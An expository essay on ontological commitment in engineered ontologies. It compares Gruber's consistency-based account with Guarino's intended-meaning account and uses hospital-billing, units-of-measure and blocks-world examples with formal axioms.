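# Ontological Commitment in Ontologies Built for Particular Human Uses

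## What an engineered ontology is

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, together with axioms that constrain what the terms can mean. Engineers write ontologies so that people and programs with separate records can exchange them without misunderstanding. The word comes from philosophy, where Ontology, usually with a capital O, is the study of what there is. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, reserved the lowercase noun for the artifact that engineers build, its usual sense in AI research.

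When a hospital bills a health insurer, the two may mean different things by "patient." The hospital's staff count anyone they are treating, including a newborn who has no policy yet and a tourist who will pay in cash, while the insurer's staff count anyone with a policy number, ill or not. The two offices can exchange files in a compatible format and still arrive at different numbers of patients, because they use the word for different groups of people. The same problem arises when an AI system receives a task in a formal vocabulary, since an instruction to shorten every patient's wait covers exactly the people the vocabulary's author chose to count as patients. Designers of restricted AI (a system meant to work in one technical domain without knowledge of people) face a sharper form of this problem, because they must decide which terms to leave out altogether.

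Guarino holds that every symbolic information system already has an ontology, because its symbols get their meaning from a particular view of the world. A hospital's billing software, for example, has one even if nobody has thought about it. Ontology engineers write such a view out so that others can inspect it and disagree with it.

### Classes, relations and axioms

A class is a kind of thing, such as Person, and its instances are the things that belong to it. A relation holds between things, as when a hospital treats someone. Logicians write a class as a predicate with one argument, Person(x), and a relation between two things as a predicate with two, treats(x, y). An axiom is a logical sentence that rules out some interpretations of these terms.

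The hospital and the insurer could begin with four classes (Person, Patient, Organization and Hospital) and two relations (treats and covers). They might constrain these terms with five axioms. In the axioms, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Every patient is a person. | ∀x (Patient(x) → Person(x)) |
| Every hospital is an organization. | ∀x (Hospital(x) → Organization(x)) |
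| Nothing is both a person and an organization. | ∀x ¬(Person(x) ∧ Organization(x)) |
| Whatever treats something is a hospital, and whatever it treats is a patient. | ∀x∀y (treats(x, y) → Hospital(x) ∧ Patient(y)) |
| Whatever covers something is an organization, and whatever it covers is a person. | ∀x∀y (covers(x, y) → Organization(x) ∧ Person(y)) |

Here, Patient is a subclass of Person, so every instance of Patient is also an instance of Person. Person and Organization are disjoint, so nothing can be an instance of both.

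Suppose the hospital now sends the insurer one fact, treats(StMarys, Anna). A reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from axioms and facts, can infer that Anna is a patient, because St Mary's treats her. It can then infer that she is a person, because every patient is one, and that she is not an organization, because nothing is both. A query for all persons will now return Anna, even though nobody entered that she is a person. Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024) give the same inference with real vocabularies in *Semantic Web*, a survey of the standards for publishing machine-readable data on the web. One of the vocabularies makes Musician a subclass of Person, so a search for persons finds Anni-Frid Lyngstad of ABBA, although her entry lists her only as a musician.

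The axioms don't imply that anyone covers Anna, and they don't make Ben, a healthy man, a patient if the insurer covers him. To that extent, the six terms resolve the dispute in the hospital's favour. But the axioms leave open whether a woman on the waiting list is a patient, because they make treatment sufficient for being a patient, though not necessary.

Logicians explain "follows from" using logical models. A logical model is an interpretation of the vocabulary that makes all the axioms true. In Guarino's version of the standard definition, it is a pair ⟨S, I⟩. S consists of a domain D, the set of things under discussion, and a set R of relations on D. I assigns a thing in D to each name and a relation in R to each predicate (a class counts as a relation with one place). One logical model for the hospital and the insurer has four things in its domain: Anna, Ben, St Mary's and the insurer.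 Person picks out Anna and Ben, Patient picks out Anna alone, Organization picks out St Mary's and the insurer, Hospital picks out St Mary's, treats links St Mary's to Anna, and covers links the insurer to Ben. If Person also picked out the insurer, the disjointness axiom would be false, so that interpretation would not be a logical model of the ontology. A conclusion follows when it is true in every logical model of the axioms and the recorded facts together.

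The definition allows an ontology's axioms to be true under interpretations its users never intended. Suppose Person refers to cars, Patient to cars in for repair, Organization to firms, Hospital to garages, and covers to the relation between a breakdown service and the cars on its books. All five axioms are still true. Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994), in *Formalizing Ontological Commitment*, observe that first-order logic, which the table above uses, is neutral between such interpretations, and that a language usually has far more logical models than its users intend. Adding axioms reduces the number of unintended models but seldom eliminates them.

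Most engineers who publish an ontology on the web write it in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics built around classes, two-place relations and a fixed set of ways to combine them. In description logic the subclass axiom shortens to Patient ⊑ Person, and the disjointness axiom to Person ⊓ Organization ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the class with no instances. Logicians designed most of these logics as restricted parts of first-order logic, giving up some expressive power so that a program can always determine, given enough time, whether a conclusion follows. The time required used to be a serious limit. Scherp and colleagues recall that in the 1990s such systems could handle a few hundred concepts at most, whereas current ones can handle SNOMED CT, a very large clinical terminology.

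OWL reasoners also check the ontology itself. If someone at the insurer adds a class CorporatePatient, for firms that buy policies for their staff, and makes it a subclass of both Patient and Organization, the reasoner will report that the class is unsatisfiable, meaning that it has no instances in any logical model. This would probably surprise the insurer's staff, whose files include many corporate clients, and show them that they had been using "patient" for whoever pays.

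### How it differs from a database schema and a knowledge base

A database schema also lists kinds of things and constrains them. One thing an ontology adds is independence from any one program. In *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, Gruber (1993) defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". He noted that conventional data modelling would use a schema or data-type declarations for this, but he chose a logical notation so that his specifications would not depend on a particular programming language or data format.

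The larger difference is in how the two treat missing information. Suppose both offices adopt one more axiom, that every patient is covered by some organization: ∀x (Patient(x) → ∃y covers(y, x)), where ∃y means "there is a y such that". In a database this would typically become a required column, and the software would reject Anna's record until a clerk filled in an insurer. An OWL reasoner accepts the record and infers that some organization covers Anna, without identifying which one. OWL works under the open-world assumption, which means that a statement isn't treated as false just because it can't be proved. A database normally treats whatever is absent from its records as false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

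OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If the rules allow each patient only one insurer and Anna's record lists two, a database reports an error, while an OWL reasoner concludes that both names refer to the same company, unless an axiom declares them distinct. As Scherp and colleagues point out, this makes plain OWL awkward for checking data that ought to be complete, and the World Wide Web Consortium has a separate language for such checks, SHACL, which assumes a closed world. A hospital that wants to catch missing policy numbers would use something like SHACL alongside its ontology.

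A knowledge base is a broader notion than an ontology. Guarino and Giaretta (1995), in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*, illustrate the relation with a theory of four sentences: every apple is a fruit, every pear is a fruit, a certain object a1 is an apple, and a1 is red. Together these form a small knowledge base, but only the first two belong to its ontology, because they state part of what the words mean and stay true whatever the facts about particular objects. Similarly, an ontology of blocks on a table would state that no block is ever on itself, but not how the blocks are currently arranged. Guarino later described an ontology as a special knowledge base whose contents a community of users takes to be always true, because of the meaning they have agreed for the vocabulary.

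The boundary therefore depends on agreement and can move. Where the law insures every resident, the axiom that some organization covers every patient may look like part of what "patient" means. In a country without such a law, the axiom is false, because a tourist who pays cash can be a patient whom no organization covers.

### Guarino's four kinds

Guarino classifies ontologies by how much they depend on a particular task or point of view. A top-level ontology, such as DOLCE (the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering), contains very general terms like space, time, object and event. A domain ontology contains the vocabulary of a field such as medicine or automobiles. Scherp and colleagues give SNOMED CT as an example, but their survey also uses it to illustrate a taxonomy, a plain hierarchy of terms that it ranks below a full ontology, so even specialists use the word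 "ontology" loosely. A task ontology contains the vocabulary of a general activity, such as diagnosing or selling. A good one for diagnosing might serve both a doctor and a mechanic.

An application ontology depends on both a field and an activity. Guarino's examples are "replaceable unit" and "spare component". A piece of metal is a spare component because of what people do when they repair machines, not because of its physical make-up. Guarino writes that such concepts often correspond to roles that things play during an activity. Patient seems to be a concept of this sort. Anna is a person throughout her life, but she is a patient only while she stands in a certain relation to people who provide care or, for the insurer, to people who settle claims. The two offices carry out different activities involving the same people, which largely explains why they agree about Person and disagree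 about Patient.

In Guarino's scheme, domain and task ontologies specialize the terms of a top-level ontology, and application ontologies often specialize both domain and task ontologies. In *Understanding, Building, And Using Ontologies*, Guarino defends a library organized this way and complains that the methods of the time favored task analysis and often left out domain analysis. In 1998 he argued for starting with the top-level ontology because it helps with integration. Two local ontologies can share logical models even when their intended meanings do not overlap, so after a merge they may only appear to agree. He concluded that it is more convenient to agree on a single top-level ontology first, and that having one for large communities of users is reasonable "at least in theory".

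The hedge seems right. The hospital and the insurer already agree that patients are persons and treatments are events, and they would still send each other the wrong numbers. A shared top level might usefully prompt both to write down when someone starts and stops being a patient, but they would still have to choose the dates themselves.

### Quine's criterion

The phrase "ontological commitment" goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *On What There Is* (1948), he wanted a test for what a theory requires there to be, one that people who disagree about what exists could both apply. Names fail as a test because one can truly deny that Pegasus exists without there being a Pegasus. Quine's test uses bound variables, such as the x in "there is an x such that …". A theory is committed to just those entities that its variables must range over for its claims to be true, or, in his slogan, "To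 be is, purely and simply, to be the value of a variable." "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs but not a further entity, whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, although they are abstract, at least until someone finds a paraphrase that avoids talking about them. By the same test, "some patients are uninsured" requires uninsured patients but not patienthood, while "some diagnoses appear in both files" requires diagnoses. Quine was clear that the test shows only what a theory claims there is, not what there is.

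On Quine's criterion, the shared ontology carries no commitment to patients. The five axioms in the table only describe what holds of patients and hospitals if there are any, so they would all be true in a world without either. The first record, treats(StMarys, Anna), adds the commitment, because it cannot be true unless there is at least one patient. But by adopting the vocabulary, the two offices have already accepted that they can no longer enter a firm as a patient and must count everyone a hospital treats as a patient. Engineers use "ontological commitment" for this second kind of thing. Much of it falls under what Quine called ideology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains ideology as, roughly, the concepts that a theory can express, and treats it as largely independent of what the theory requires to exist.

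Quine attributes ontological commitments first to theories, and to people only through the theories they accept, whereas engineers attribute them to the programs and organizations that adopt a vocabulary. According to the Stanford entry, a theory has no commitments until someone has interpreted its symbols, while Guarino uses "ontological commitment" for the interpretation itself. Gruber departs furthest from Quine when he writes that, for AI systems, what exists is what can be represented. On those terms, a programmer at the insurer can add a class Diagnosis without any opinion on whether diagnoses exist over and above sick people and the doctors who examine them.

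## Gruber: commitment as an agreement to use words consistently

The programmer who adds Diagnosis without a view on diagnoses still takes on an obligation. If she defines a diagnosis as something a doctor makes, her program can't record a patient's own guess as a Diagnosis, because the hospital's program will treat the entry as a doctor's finding. Gruber based his account of ontological commitment on this kind of obligation. He first presented it at a workshop in Padua in 1993, and the journal version that most people cite appeared in 1995. By his definition, an agent commits to an ontology when nothing it observably does contradicts the ontology's definitions. "Agent" here covers any program that accepts facts or answers queries, including an ordinary database server.

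### Judging a program from outside

The definition relies on an idea that the AI researcher Allen Newell presented in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers can describe one computer as circuits, as logic gates or as a program working on symbols, and each description leaves out the details of the level below. Newell proposed one more level, above the program, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. The observer predicts the system's behaviour by assuming that an agent will select an action it knows will lead to one of its goals, which Newell called the principle of rationality. For Newell, knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. He did not identify it with any data structure inside the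 machine.

Such a description often doesn't determine the system's behaviour. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and must signal one of them to her lover. Someone who knew everything she knew and everything she wanted still couldn't work out which door she chose. Newell therefore called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", but he thought it useful because people constantly have to predict the behaviour of systems whose insides they can't see.

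Gruber adopted the outside view, and the actions he considered were exchanges of sentences through an interface with two operations, "tell" and "ask." Levesque (1984), in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation*, had characterized knowledge bases by what users can ask them or tell them about a domain, rather than by their internal structures. The hospital's program can therefore tell the insurer's program that St Mary's treats Anna, or ask it who covers her, while each office stores its records in its own way. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, compares an ontology to the type declarations in a software library. A compiler uses those declarations to check that one procedure passes another the right sort of data, without examining how either works inside. Software can likewise check whether the sentences two programs exchange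 are logically consistent with the ontology.

Suppose the hospital tells the insurer's program treats(StMarys, Anna) and then asks whether Anna is a patient. The program breaks the commitment if it answers "no," because the axioms imply that everyone a hospital treats is a patient, but it may answer "unknown." Gruber describes this as a guarantee of consistency but not completeness. The parties share a vocabulary but not a knowledge base, and each has information the other lacks, so neither promises to answer every question the vocabulary can express. Gruber also regarded specifying what a program can infer as an open research problem. He asks for less here than Newell, who treated an agent with a set of logical sentences as knowing everything that follows from them. Newell admitted that this describes a person with a new set of mathematical axioms rather poorly.

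The weaker guarantee is still useful. In one of Gruber's examples, several library servers share an ontology in which every author has written at least one document and has exactly one name. A program queries one server for books by Marvin Minsky, whom the servers list as an author, and the server has no record of any. The program can infer that a book exists and try another server. Once a server supplies the author's name, the program can stop looking for it, because each author has only one. But a program that answers "unknown" to every query satisfies the definition for any ontology. A buyer who wants a useful program therefore also needs a list of the questions it can answer.

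### Five criteria for a designer

Gruber thought of ontologies as designed objects, so he wanted criteria based on their purpose and not on "a priori notions of naturalness or Truth". The realists behind Basic Formal Ontology reject that choice. Gruber proposed five criteria. The examples in the last column apply them to the hospital and the insurer.

| Criterion | What it asks of the designer | How the two offices could break it |
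|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Define terms objectively, in logic where possible, and document them in ordinary language. Prefer complete definitions, which give conditions both necessary and sufficient. | They define a patient as "anyone the ward is worried about." |
| Coherence | Let nothing follow from the axioms that contradicts a definition or an example, including the informal ones. | Their documentation gives an uninsured newborn as an example of a patient, and an axiom requires every patient to have a policy. |
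| Extendibility | Let users define new, more special terms without revising the existing definitions. | They define a patient as an inpatient or an outpatient, and then the hospital starts treating people at home. |
| Minimal encoding bias | Avoid choices that serve only the convenience of notation or implementation. | They define a patient as a nine-digit number, because the hospital's database uses one as its key. |
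| Minimal ontological commitment | Claim as little about the world as the intended sharing allows, and define only the terms it needs. | They require every patient to have a diagnosis, although they exchange only bills. |

To meet the last criterion, Gruber says the designer should specify the weakest theory that will do the job, which is the one with the most logical models.

Gruber argues that minimal commitment is compatible with clarity, even though a clear definition narrows what a term can mean. Clarity concerns the definitions of terms, while commitment concerns the conceptualization that the terms describe. A designer should make few distinctions but define each one as tightly as possible.

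Gruber's reply works for some definitions. Suppose the offices add a class CoveredPatient and define it by ∀x (CoveredPatient(x) ↔ Patient(x) ∧ ∃y covers(y, x)), where ↔ means "if and only if." This definition is as tight as possible, yet it rules out no situation that the old axioms allowed, because each logical model of the old axioms extends to exactly one logical model of the new ones. Logicians call such a definition conservative. The axiom that some organization covers every patient is not conservative, because it excludes the tourist who pays cash. Gruber acknowledges that conservative definitions alone can't specify a conceptualization, and that designers also need axioms that constrain what the terms can mean. With those axioms, more clarity means fewer logical models, so his reply doesn't remove the conflict.

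Extendibility also seems to conflict with minimal commitment, because an ontology that anticipates many tasks might need a vocabulary large enough for all of them. Gruber proposes keeping the theory general and giving users the means to define special terms themselves. His first worked example, developed with Greg Olsen, lets users define units of measure this way.

### Six feet and two yards

Engineers exchange equations such as f = kx + c and rely on the reader to know whether x is a number or a length, whether it varies over time, and what units it is measured in. Gruber and Olsen wanted programs to exchange such equations without ambiguity about these details. A central concept in their ontology is the physical quantity, which Gruber explains as the extent of some property in the world, such as the length of a piece of railway track, however anyone represents or measures it.

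He begins with a deliberately weak first version, in which a physical quantity is anything with a magnitude and a unit of the right sorts:

PhysicalQuantity(q) ↔ DoubleFloat(magnitude(q)) ∧ unit(q) ∈ {meter, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole, candela}

Double-float is a computer format that stores numbers to a limited precision. Gruber calls its presence here encoding bias, since a length doesn't have a number of bits. The list of units is also encoding bias, though less obviously, because what people mean by a length doesn't depend on any particular set of units. The list also fails on extendibility, because nobody can add the foot without rewriting the definition of a quantity. Nobody can state a speed either, because the list contains meters and seconds but not meters per second.

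Version 2 replaces the number format with a class Magnitude and the list with a class UnitOfMeasure. Every real number is a magnitude, but the definition allows other magnitudes, and separate ontologies add vectors and tensors. A program that handles only plain numbers can commit to the basic theory alone. This supports minimal commitment, which Gruber wants because he assumes that a greater commitment requires a more complex program. To make the ontology extendible, he adds two operations that build new units from basic ones, the first like multiplication and the second like raising to a power. Meter per second is the meter combined with the second raised to the power −1, and an engineer who needs an unusual unit can construct it without changing the definition of a quantity.

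In the new version, 6 feet and 2 yards are provably different quantities, although they are the same length. The unit of 6 feet is the foot and the unit of 2 yards is the yard. If they were the same quantity, they would have the same unit, but the foot is not the yard. Version 1 had the same flaw, but the flaw did not show there because each of the seven units measures a different thing.

The axioms of version 2 don't contradict one another, so a reasoner would detect no error. They are incoherent only when compared with what engineers mean by a length. Gruber concedes in a footnote that "we have no means of mechanically verifying coherence with the conceptualization". Software can derive consequences from the axioms, but a person who knows about feet and yards has to notice that one of those consequences is false. Gruber traces the mistake to the object-oriented programming habit of encoding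 a quantity as a record with two fields.

Version 3 restores coherence by making magnitude a function of a quantity and the unit in which someone requests it, rather than a property of the quantity alone. If L is the length in question, magnitude(L, foot) = 6 and magnitude(L, yard) = 2, so 6 feet and 2 yards can both be L.

Nothing so far explains why 1000 meters per second can be compared with 1 mile per hour but not with 6 meters. For clarity, Gruber therefore introduces physical dimensions, such as length, time and velocity, and requires every unit and every quantity to have one. A quantity has a magnitude in a given unit only if the two share a dimension, so a length has no magnitude in seconds.

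Gruber maintains that these constraints add clarity "without changing the ontological commitment", because they only make explicit what engineers already understand. That is hard to accept by his own measure, since some logical models of the earlier axioms gave a length a magnitude in seconds, and the new axioms exclude all of those models. Quine's test also suggests that the commitment changed, because anyone who now asserts that there is a quantity must also accept that there is a dimension for it to have.

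Gruber does say that the final axiom increases the commitment:

∀q∀u (PhysicalQuantity(q) ∧ UnitOfMeasure(u) ∧ dimension(q) = dimension(u) → ∃m magnitude(q, u) = m)

In words, every quantity has a magnitude in every unit of its dimension. Without the axiom, L might have a magnitude in feet but none in yards. The axiom lets programs convert units. Yves Peligry, a colleague at Stanford, wrote a program that reads unit definitions from other ontologies, such as one for the SI system, checks whether they are sufficient for a conversion, and returns the number. A program that works only in meters can accept that a length has some magnitude in yards without being able to calculate it, and can send the conversion to Peligry's program.

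Still, engineers are as sure that a length in feet can be restated in yards as they are that lengths don't come in seconds. If the dimension axioms add no commitment because engineers already share that understanding, this one shouldn't add any either. No single rule seems to lead to both of Gruber's conclusions. In his example, "minimal" works well enough as advice to leave out whatever the users don't need, but it is not a quantity that two designers could calculate and compare.

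### Documents and dates behind a bibliography

Gruber's second example shows how much the advice depends on the users. The references in a bibliography contain strings and numbers, such as a title, an author's name, a publisher's name and a year. An ontology with the fewest possible terms would describe only those. Gruber's also contains documents, authors, publishers and time points, none of which are data in a reference. A time point is a single moment in history, and the year in a reference is the year of the time point at which the document was published.

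Gruber asks why programs that exchange references should commit to time points if they never reason about moments in history. He justifies the commitment by the ontology's intended uses, which included translating between existing databases and searching them over a network. Time points let a program recognize that "1993" and "March 1993" may be dates for the same article. The vocabulary must also include documents for a designer to state that two papers in one edited collection have the same publisher and date because they are in the same document. A database can then use that rule to catch typing errors. A rule that every date must have a day, a month and a year would require precision that many records lack, and Gruber would count it as encoding bias.

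Gruber argues that recording the year as an integer in the Western calendar is not a fault like the fixed list of units, because whole-number years are part of how people write references, and the ontology keeps them separate from the moments they refer to. A program that uses the Chinese calendar can read the Western year and convert it. By contrast, an employee number that exists only because a database needed a key has no place in a shared ontology.

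In *A Translation Approach*, Gruber also gives a definition that requires an author's name to be the person's real name, and notes that it rules out pen names. Under that definition, no server could list George Eliot as the author's name for *Middlemarch*. A later version allows one author several names because writers do publish under pen names, which is a fact about the world rather than about any database. By Gruber's criteria, the old axiom was wrong because it was false of the world the ontology described and because sharing references didn't require it.

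Gruber holds that both examples satisfy minimal commitment, although the engineering ontology is a strong theory and the bibliographic one is weak. Engineers have exact laws about quantities and benefit greatly from programs that respect them, while librarians have few exact laws about authors. A designer can therefore apply the criterion only after listing the intended uses. If the only use were to print reference lists, the time points would be unnecessary. If the designer forgets a use, the minimal ontology for the remaining uses may be too weak for the forgotten one.

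Gruber reports a more basic doubt from Simmons, who had worked on an ontology for LILOG, a natural language processing project. Simmons concluded that criteria like these, which apply to any subject, matter less than whether the ontology's theory is valid. Gruber responds that the purposes differ. An ontology for processing language has to account for the distinctions that language makes, whereas in his own work on sharing knowledge among programs, a good model of the world "was not the dominant criterion". But his revisions look closer to Simmons's view than this response suggests. He gave up version 2 because its quantities were not like real lengths, and he let authors have pen names because real authors have them.

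### Committing to words without understanding them

Even the finished axioms leave the meaning of some terms largely open. Gruber calls a term primitive if its definition is incomplete, and says that its meaning then depends on the documentation and on background knowledge shared by author and reader. He could have completed the definitions of some primitives, for example by defining magnitude to mean real number. But unit of measure has to get its meaning from human interpretation, because a meter is a unit "purely by convention".

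Gruber's axioms for building units are far from fixing what a unit is. Suppose "unit of measure" means positive number, combining units means multiplying them, and raising a unit to a power means raising the number to that power. Let the meter be 2 and the second be 3. The axioms are then all true, because they become ordinary laws of arithmetic. Readers reject this interpretation at once because they already know what a meter is, but nothing in the axioms excludes it.

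By Gruber's definition, a program can commit to a vocabulary it doesn't understand. Peligry's converter contains dimensions and ratios, and nothing about cloth, roads or the committees that define the meter, but it commits because its answers are consistent with the definitions. Gruber explains in a footnote to *A Translation Approach* that "it is the programmers of those systems who commit to using terms consistently", and that the programmers also share the meanings. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a similar division of labour in its section *Questions and Answers*. The computer determines whether a statement follows from the information it has, and a user who knows what the symbols mean interprets the answer.

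The same definition may also admit programs that ought to fail. Suppose a garage adopts the hospital and insurer's vocabulary and records cars in for repair under Patient. Its program will never give an answer that contradicts the axioms. But in *A Translation Approach* Gruber requires agents to respect the documentation as well as the axioms, and the documentation would presumably mention human beings, so on that stricter reading the garage has broken the agreement. The check is then no longer mechanical, because someone has to read the documentation and find out what the garage keeps in its files. Guarino's account of commitment starts from this problem and replaces consistent behaviour with intended meaning.

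Gruber later described a real case of this kind in an interview, *Tom Gruber in AIS SIGSEMIS Bulletin!!!* (2004). Web links depend on an agreement that an address identifies the same object no matter who uses it, when, or from which page. The programmers of many early web servers put temporary details of each visit into the address. Their servers were formally compatible with the web's standards, which Gruber thought were ambiguous on this point, but people couldn't search for the pages, bookmark them or mention them in an email. He concluded that designers should make an ontology easy to follow by providing automated tests for its formal parts and well-written documentation for the rest. He also called every ontology a treaty among people.

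Newell's observer would have noticed sooner that the garage was using "Patient" for cars, because he can see both what an agent does and the environment it acts in. A partner who can only tell and ask receives only sentences. If the program sent an ambulance for every Patient, an ambulance would arrive to collect a car. Similarly, if a machine cut cloth to order, people could see from the cloth whether its programmers had the right length in mind for "yard." The more a system does besides answering queries, the more chances people have to discover that its words are attached to the wrong things, although some of those discoveries will be expensive.

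This account is attractive to a designer of restricted AI because a program can use a term like "unit of measure" correctly without representing the human conventions it depends on or the people who follow them. The documentation's authors and readers supply that knowledge. This works for uses that the axioms and the programmers' tests cover. They don't cover a request to print a drug's dose in whichever unit nurses are least likely to misread, because Peligry's converter can produce the dose in every available unit but has no basis for choosing one.

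## Guarino: commitment as the intended meaning of the words

The garage that records cars under Patient may pass Gruber's test although its staff mean something different by the word. The test can also fail to connect programs whose users mean the same thing. Suppose a hospital in Milan uses the five axioms with Italian words, so that Anna is a Paziente there. The staff of both hospitals agree about who is a patient, but each program is committed only to using its own words consistently, so the two share no commitment by Gruber's definition. Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta called this notion of commitment syntactic in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*. They thought that an English and an Italian vocabulary should be able to share an ontology, so commitment has to concern what the words mean.

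They also considered Quine's criterion too weak, because it misses distinctions that people take for granted when they choose their predicates. By Quine's test, ∃x (Apple(x) ∧ Red(x)) requires something that is both an apple and red. It doesn't settle whether that thing is an apple that happens to be red or an instance of redness that happens to be an apple. Nearly everyone assumes the former, and part of that assumption is that the thing could have been green but couldn't have been anything other than an apple. Guarino and Giaretta write this kind of constraint with □, which means "in every possible world," where a possible world is a complete way things could be.

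□∀x (Apple(x) → □Apple(x))

In words, whatever is an apple in one world is an apple in all of them. Guarino and colleagues call such a predicate rigid. In the hospital's vocabulary, Person would presumably be rigid and Patient would not, since Anna could have stayed healthy. None of the five axioms expresses this difference, because each describes one situation at a time. Guarino and colleagues proposed stating such constraints in a separate, richer language, which the program would never reason with, to help people understand what the program's vocabulary presupposes.

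### What stays the same when the blocks move

Gruber had borrowed the word "conceptualization" from a textbook by Genesereth and Nilsson, *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). There it means a set of objects and the relations among them, where each relation is just its extension, the list of things it holds of or between. In their example of five blocks in two piles, the relation "table," which holds of any block resting on the table, is the set {c, e}. Guarino and Giaretta rearranged the blocks, moving c on top of d and making a separate stack of a and b. This changes the lists, so by the textbook's definition it also changes the conceptualization, although "on" and "table" still mean the same thing. They concluded that the textbook had described a state of affairs, and that the meaning of a relation must be whatever stays constant across arrangements.

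Guarino represents this constant element as a function. Given a possible world, it returns the relation's extension in that world.

| Symbol | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| D | domain | The things under discussion |
| W | set of possible worlds | The complete states those things could be in |
| ⟨D, W⟩ | domain space | The domain together with its worlds |
| ρ | conceptual relation | A function that takes a world in W and returns an extension on D |
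| ℜ | set of conceptual relations | The relations that matter for the purpose at hand |
| C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩ | conceptualization | The domain, its worlds and the relevant conceptual relations |
| ℑ | intensional interpretation | An assignment of a thing in D to each name and a conceptual relation in ℜ to each predicate |
| K = ⟨C, ℑ⟩ | ontological commitment | A conceptualization together with the assignment that links a vocabulary to it |

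Patient and Paziente can now have the same conceptual relation assigned to them, so the two hospitals can share a conceptualization.

A logical model gives each predicate one extension. It is an intended model if each name refers to what ℑ assigns to it, and if there is some world w in which every predicate p has the extension its conceptual relation gives it there, that is, I(p) = ℑ(p)(w). An ontology is then a set of axioms designed so that its models come as close as possible to the intended ones.

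### Three blocks on a table

The numbers in this illustration are not Guarino's. Three blocks of equal size, a, b and c, stand on a table with three marked spots, and each block sits squarely on a spot or on another block. The worlds in W are the 60 possible arrangements. Six have the blocks apart, 36 have a pile of two and a single block, and 18 have one pile of three. The only relevant conceptual relation is "directly on," which returns, for each arrangement, the pairs (x, y) where x rests directly on y. These pairs don't depend on which spot a pile stands on, so the relation has only 13 different extensions: one for blocks apart, six for a pile of two and six for a pile of three.

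Without axioms, the word "on" would have far more possible extensions. Three blocks form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs such as (a, a), and each pair may or may not be in the extension, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Each axiom rules out some of them.

| Axiom | In logic | What it excludes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is on itself (irreflexivity). | ∀x ¬on(x, x) | A block that rests on itself | 64 |
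| If x is on y, then y is not on x (asymmetry). | ∀x∀y (on(x, y) → ¬on(y, x)) | Two blocks that rest on each other | 27 |
| At most one block is directly on any block, and each block is directly on at most one. | ∀x∀y∀z (on(x, z) ∧ on(y, z) → x = y) and ∀x∀y∀z (on(z, x) ∧ on(z, y) → x = y) | Two blocks side by side on a third, and one block across two others | 15 |
| There are no circles of three. | ∀x∀y∀z ¬(on(x, y) ∧ on(y, z) ∧ on(z, x)) | a on b, b on c and c on a, or the reverse | 13 |

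The step from 27 to 15 also removes six extensions of the kind where a is on b, b is on c, and a is also on c. In these, "on" means "above" rather than "directly on."

An axiom can exclude too much. If the spots were close enough for one block to lie across two others, that arrangement would belong to W, but the third axiom would rule it out. The ontology would then fail to approximate the conceptualization, because Guarino requires its logical models to include every intended model. A missing axiom may let in unintended models, but this requirement allows that.

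The 13 remaining extensions still don't restrict the vocabulary to blocks, just as the hospital's axioms didn't exclude cars in for repair. If a, b and c are people standing in queues, and "on" means "directly behind," all the axioms are still true. More axioms wouldn't help, because first-order axioms can't distinguish between two structures with the same shape. The last axiom also works only for three blocks. If a fourth is added, the four could form a circle, and if "on" is the only relation, the designer needs a new axiom for every length of circle.

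The requirement of a single world w matters once there is a second predicate. Let "above" hold between a block and every block lower in its pile. This predicate also has 13 extensions, one for each stacking, so choosing an extension separately for each predicate would allow 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. Only 13 of these come from a single arrangement. In one of the others, a is directly on b but nothing is above anything. Guarino made a mistake in the single-world clause of the published paper and corrected it in an amended version.

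### Why intended models are a weak guide to meaning

In the illustration, 60 worlds give only 13 intended models. For example, six worlds share the model in which a is on b and c stands alone. Guarino observes that one therefore cannot, in general, recover the function that links worlds and extensions from the intended models. He calls a set of intended models only a weak characterization of a conceptualization, because it excludes absurd interpretations without describing what the words mean.

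Suppose a second person describing the blocks uses "on" to mean "directly under." Whenever blocks are stacked, the two people list opposite pairs. But reversing every pair in a possible stacking always gives another possible stacking, so the two people have the same 13 intended models. Any axiom about "on" that is true for one is true for the other.

Guarino's remedy is to enlarge the domain until a logical model contains enough to identify its world. For the blocks, that means adding places to D and a relation between blocks and places. Each of the 60 arrangements then has its own intended model, and we can identify the person who means "under" because the block she lists as "on" another occupies the lower place. Guarino would call an ontology "perfect" if it had exactly these models. First-order axioms can't achieve that because of the queues, but they can come closer than before.

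A detailed ontology takes more work to write, and programs reason with it more slowly. Guarino therefore separates detailed reference ontologies, which people consult occasionally to establish what a vocabulary means, from small ones that programs use while they run. He recommends the small kind for users who already agree on the underlying conceptualization. Gruber's advice to claim as little as possible is also sound when users have that agreement.

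### Two ontologies that only seem to agree

Loose axioms are most dangerous when engineers combine systems. According to Guarino, two systems that use the same language can communicate only if their intended models overlap. Suppose program A uses "on" for "directly on," while program B uses it for "in the same pile as." B's extensions of "on" always contain (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c), because every block is in the same pile as itself. A's never contain these pairs, because no block is directly on itself, so the programs have no intended model in common.

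Their ontologies may still overlap. Suppose A's designer writes one axiom, that each block is on at most one thing, and B's designer writes that whenever x is on y, y is on x. Each axiom allows 64 of the 512 extensions, and 14 extensions satisfy both. If an engineer merges the two ontologies, the reasoner therefore reports no inconsistency, even though the programs disagree about every arrangement.

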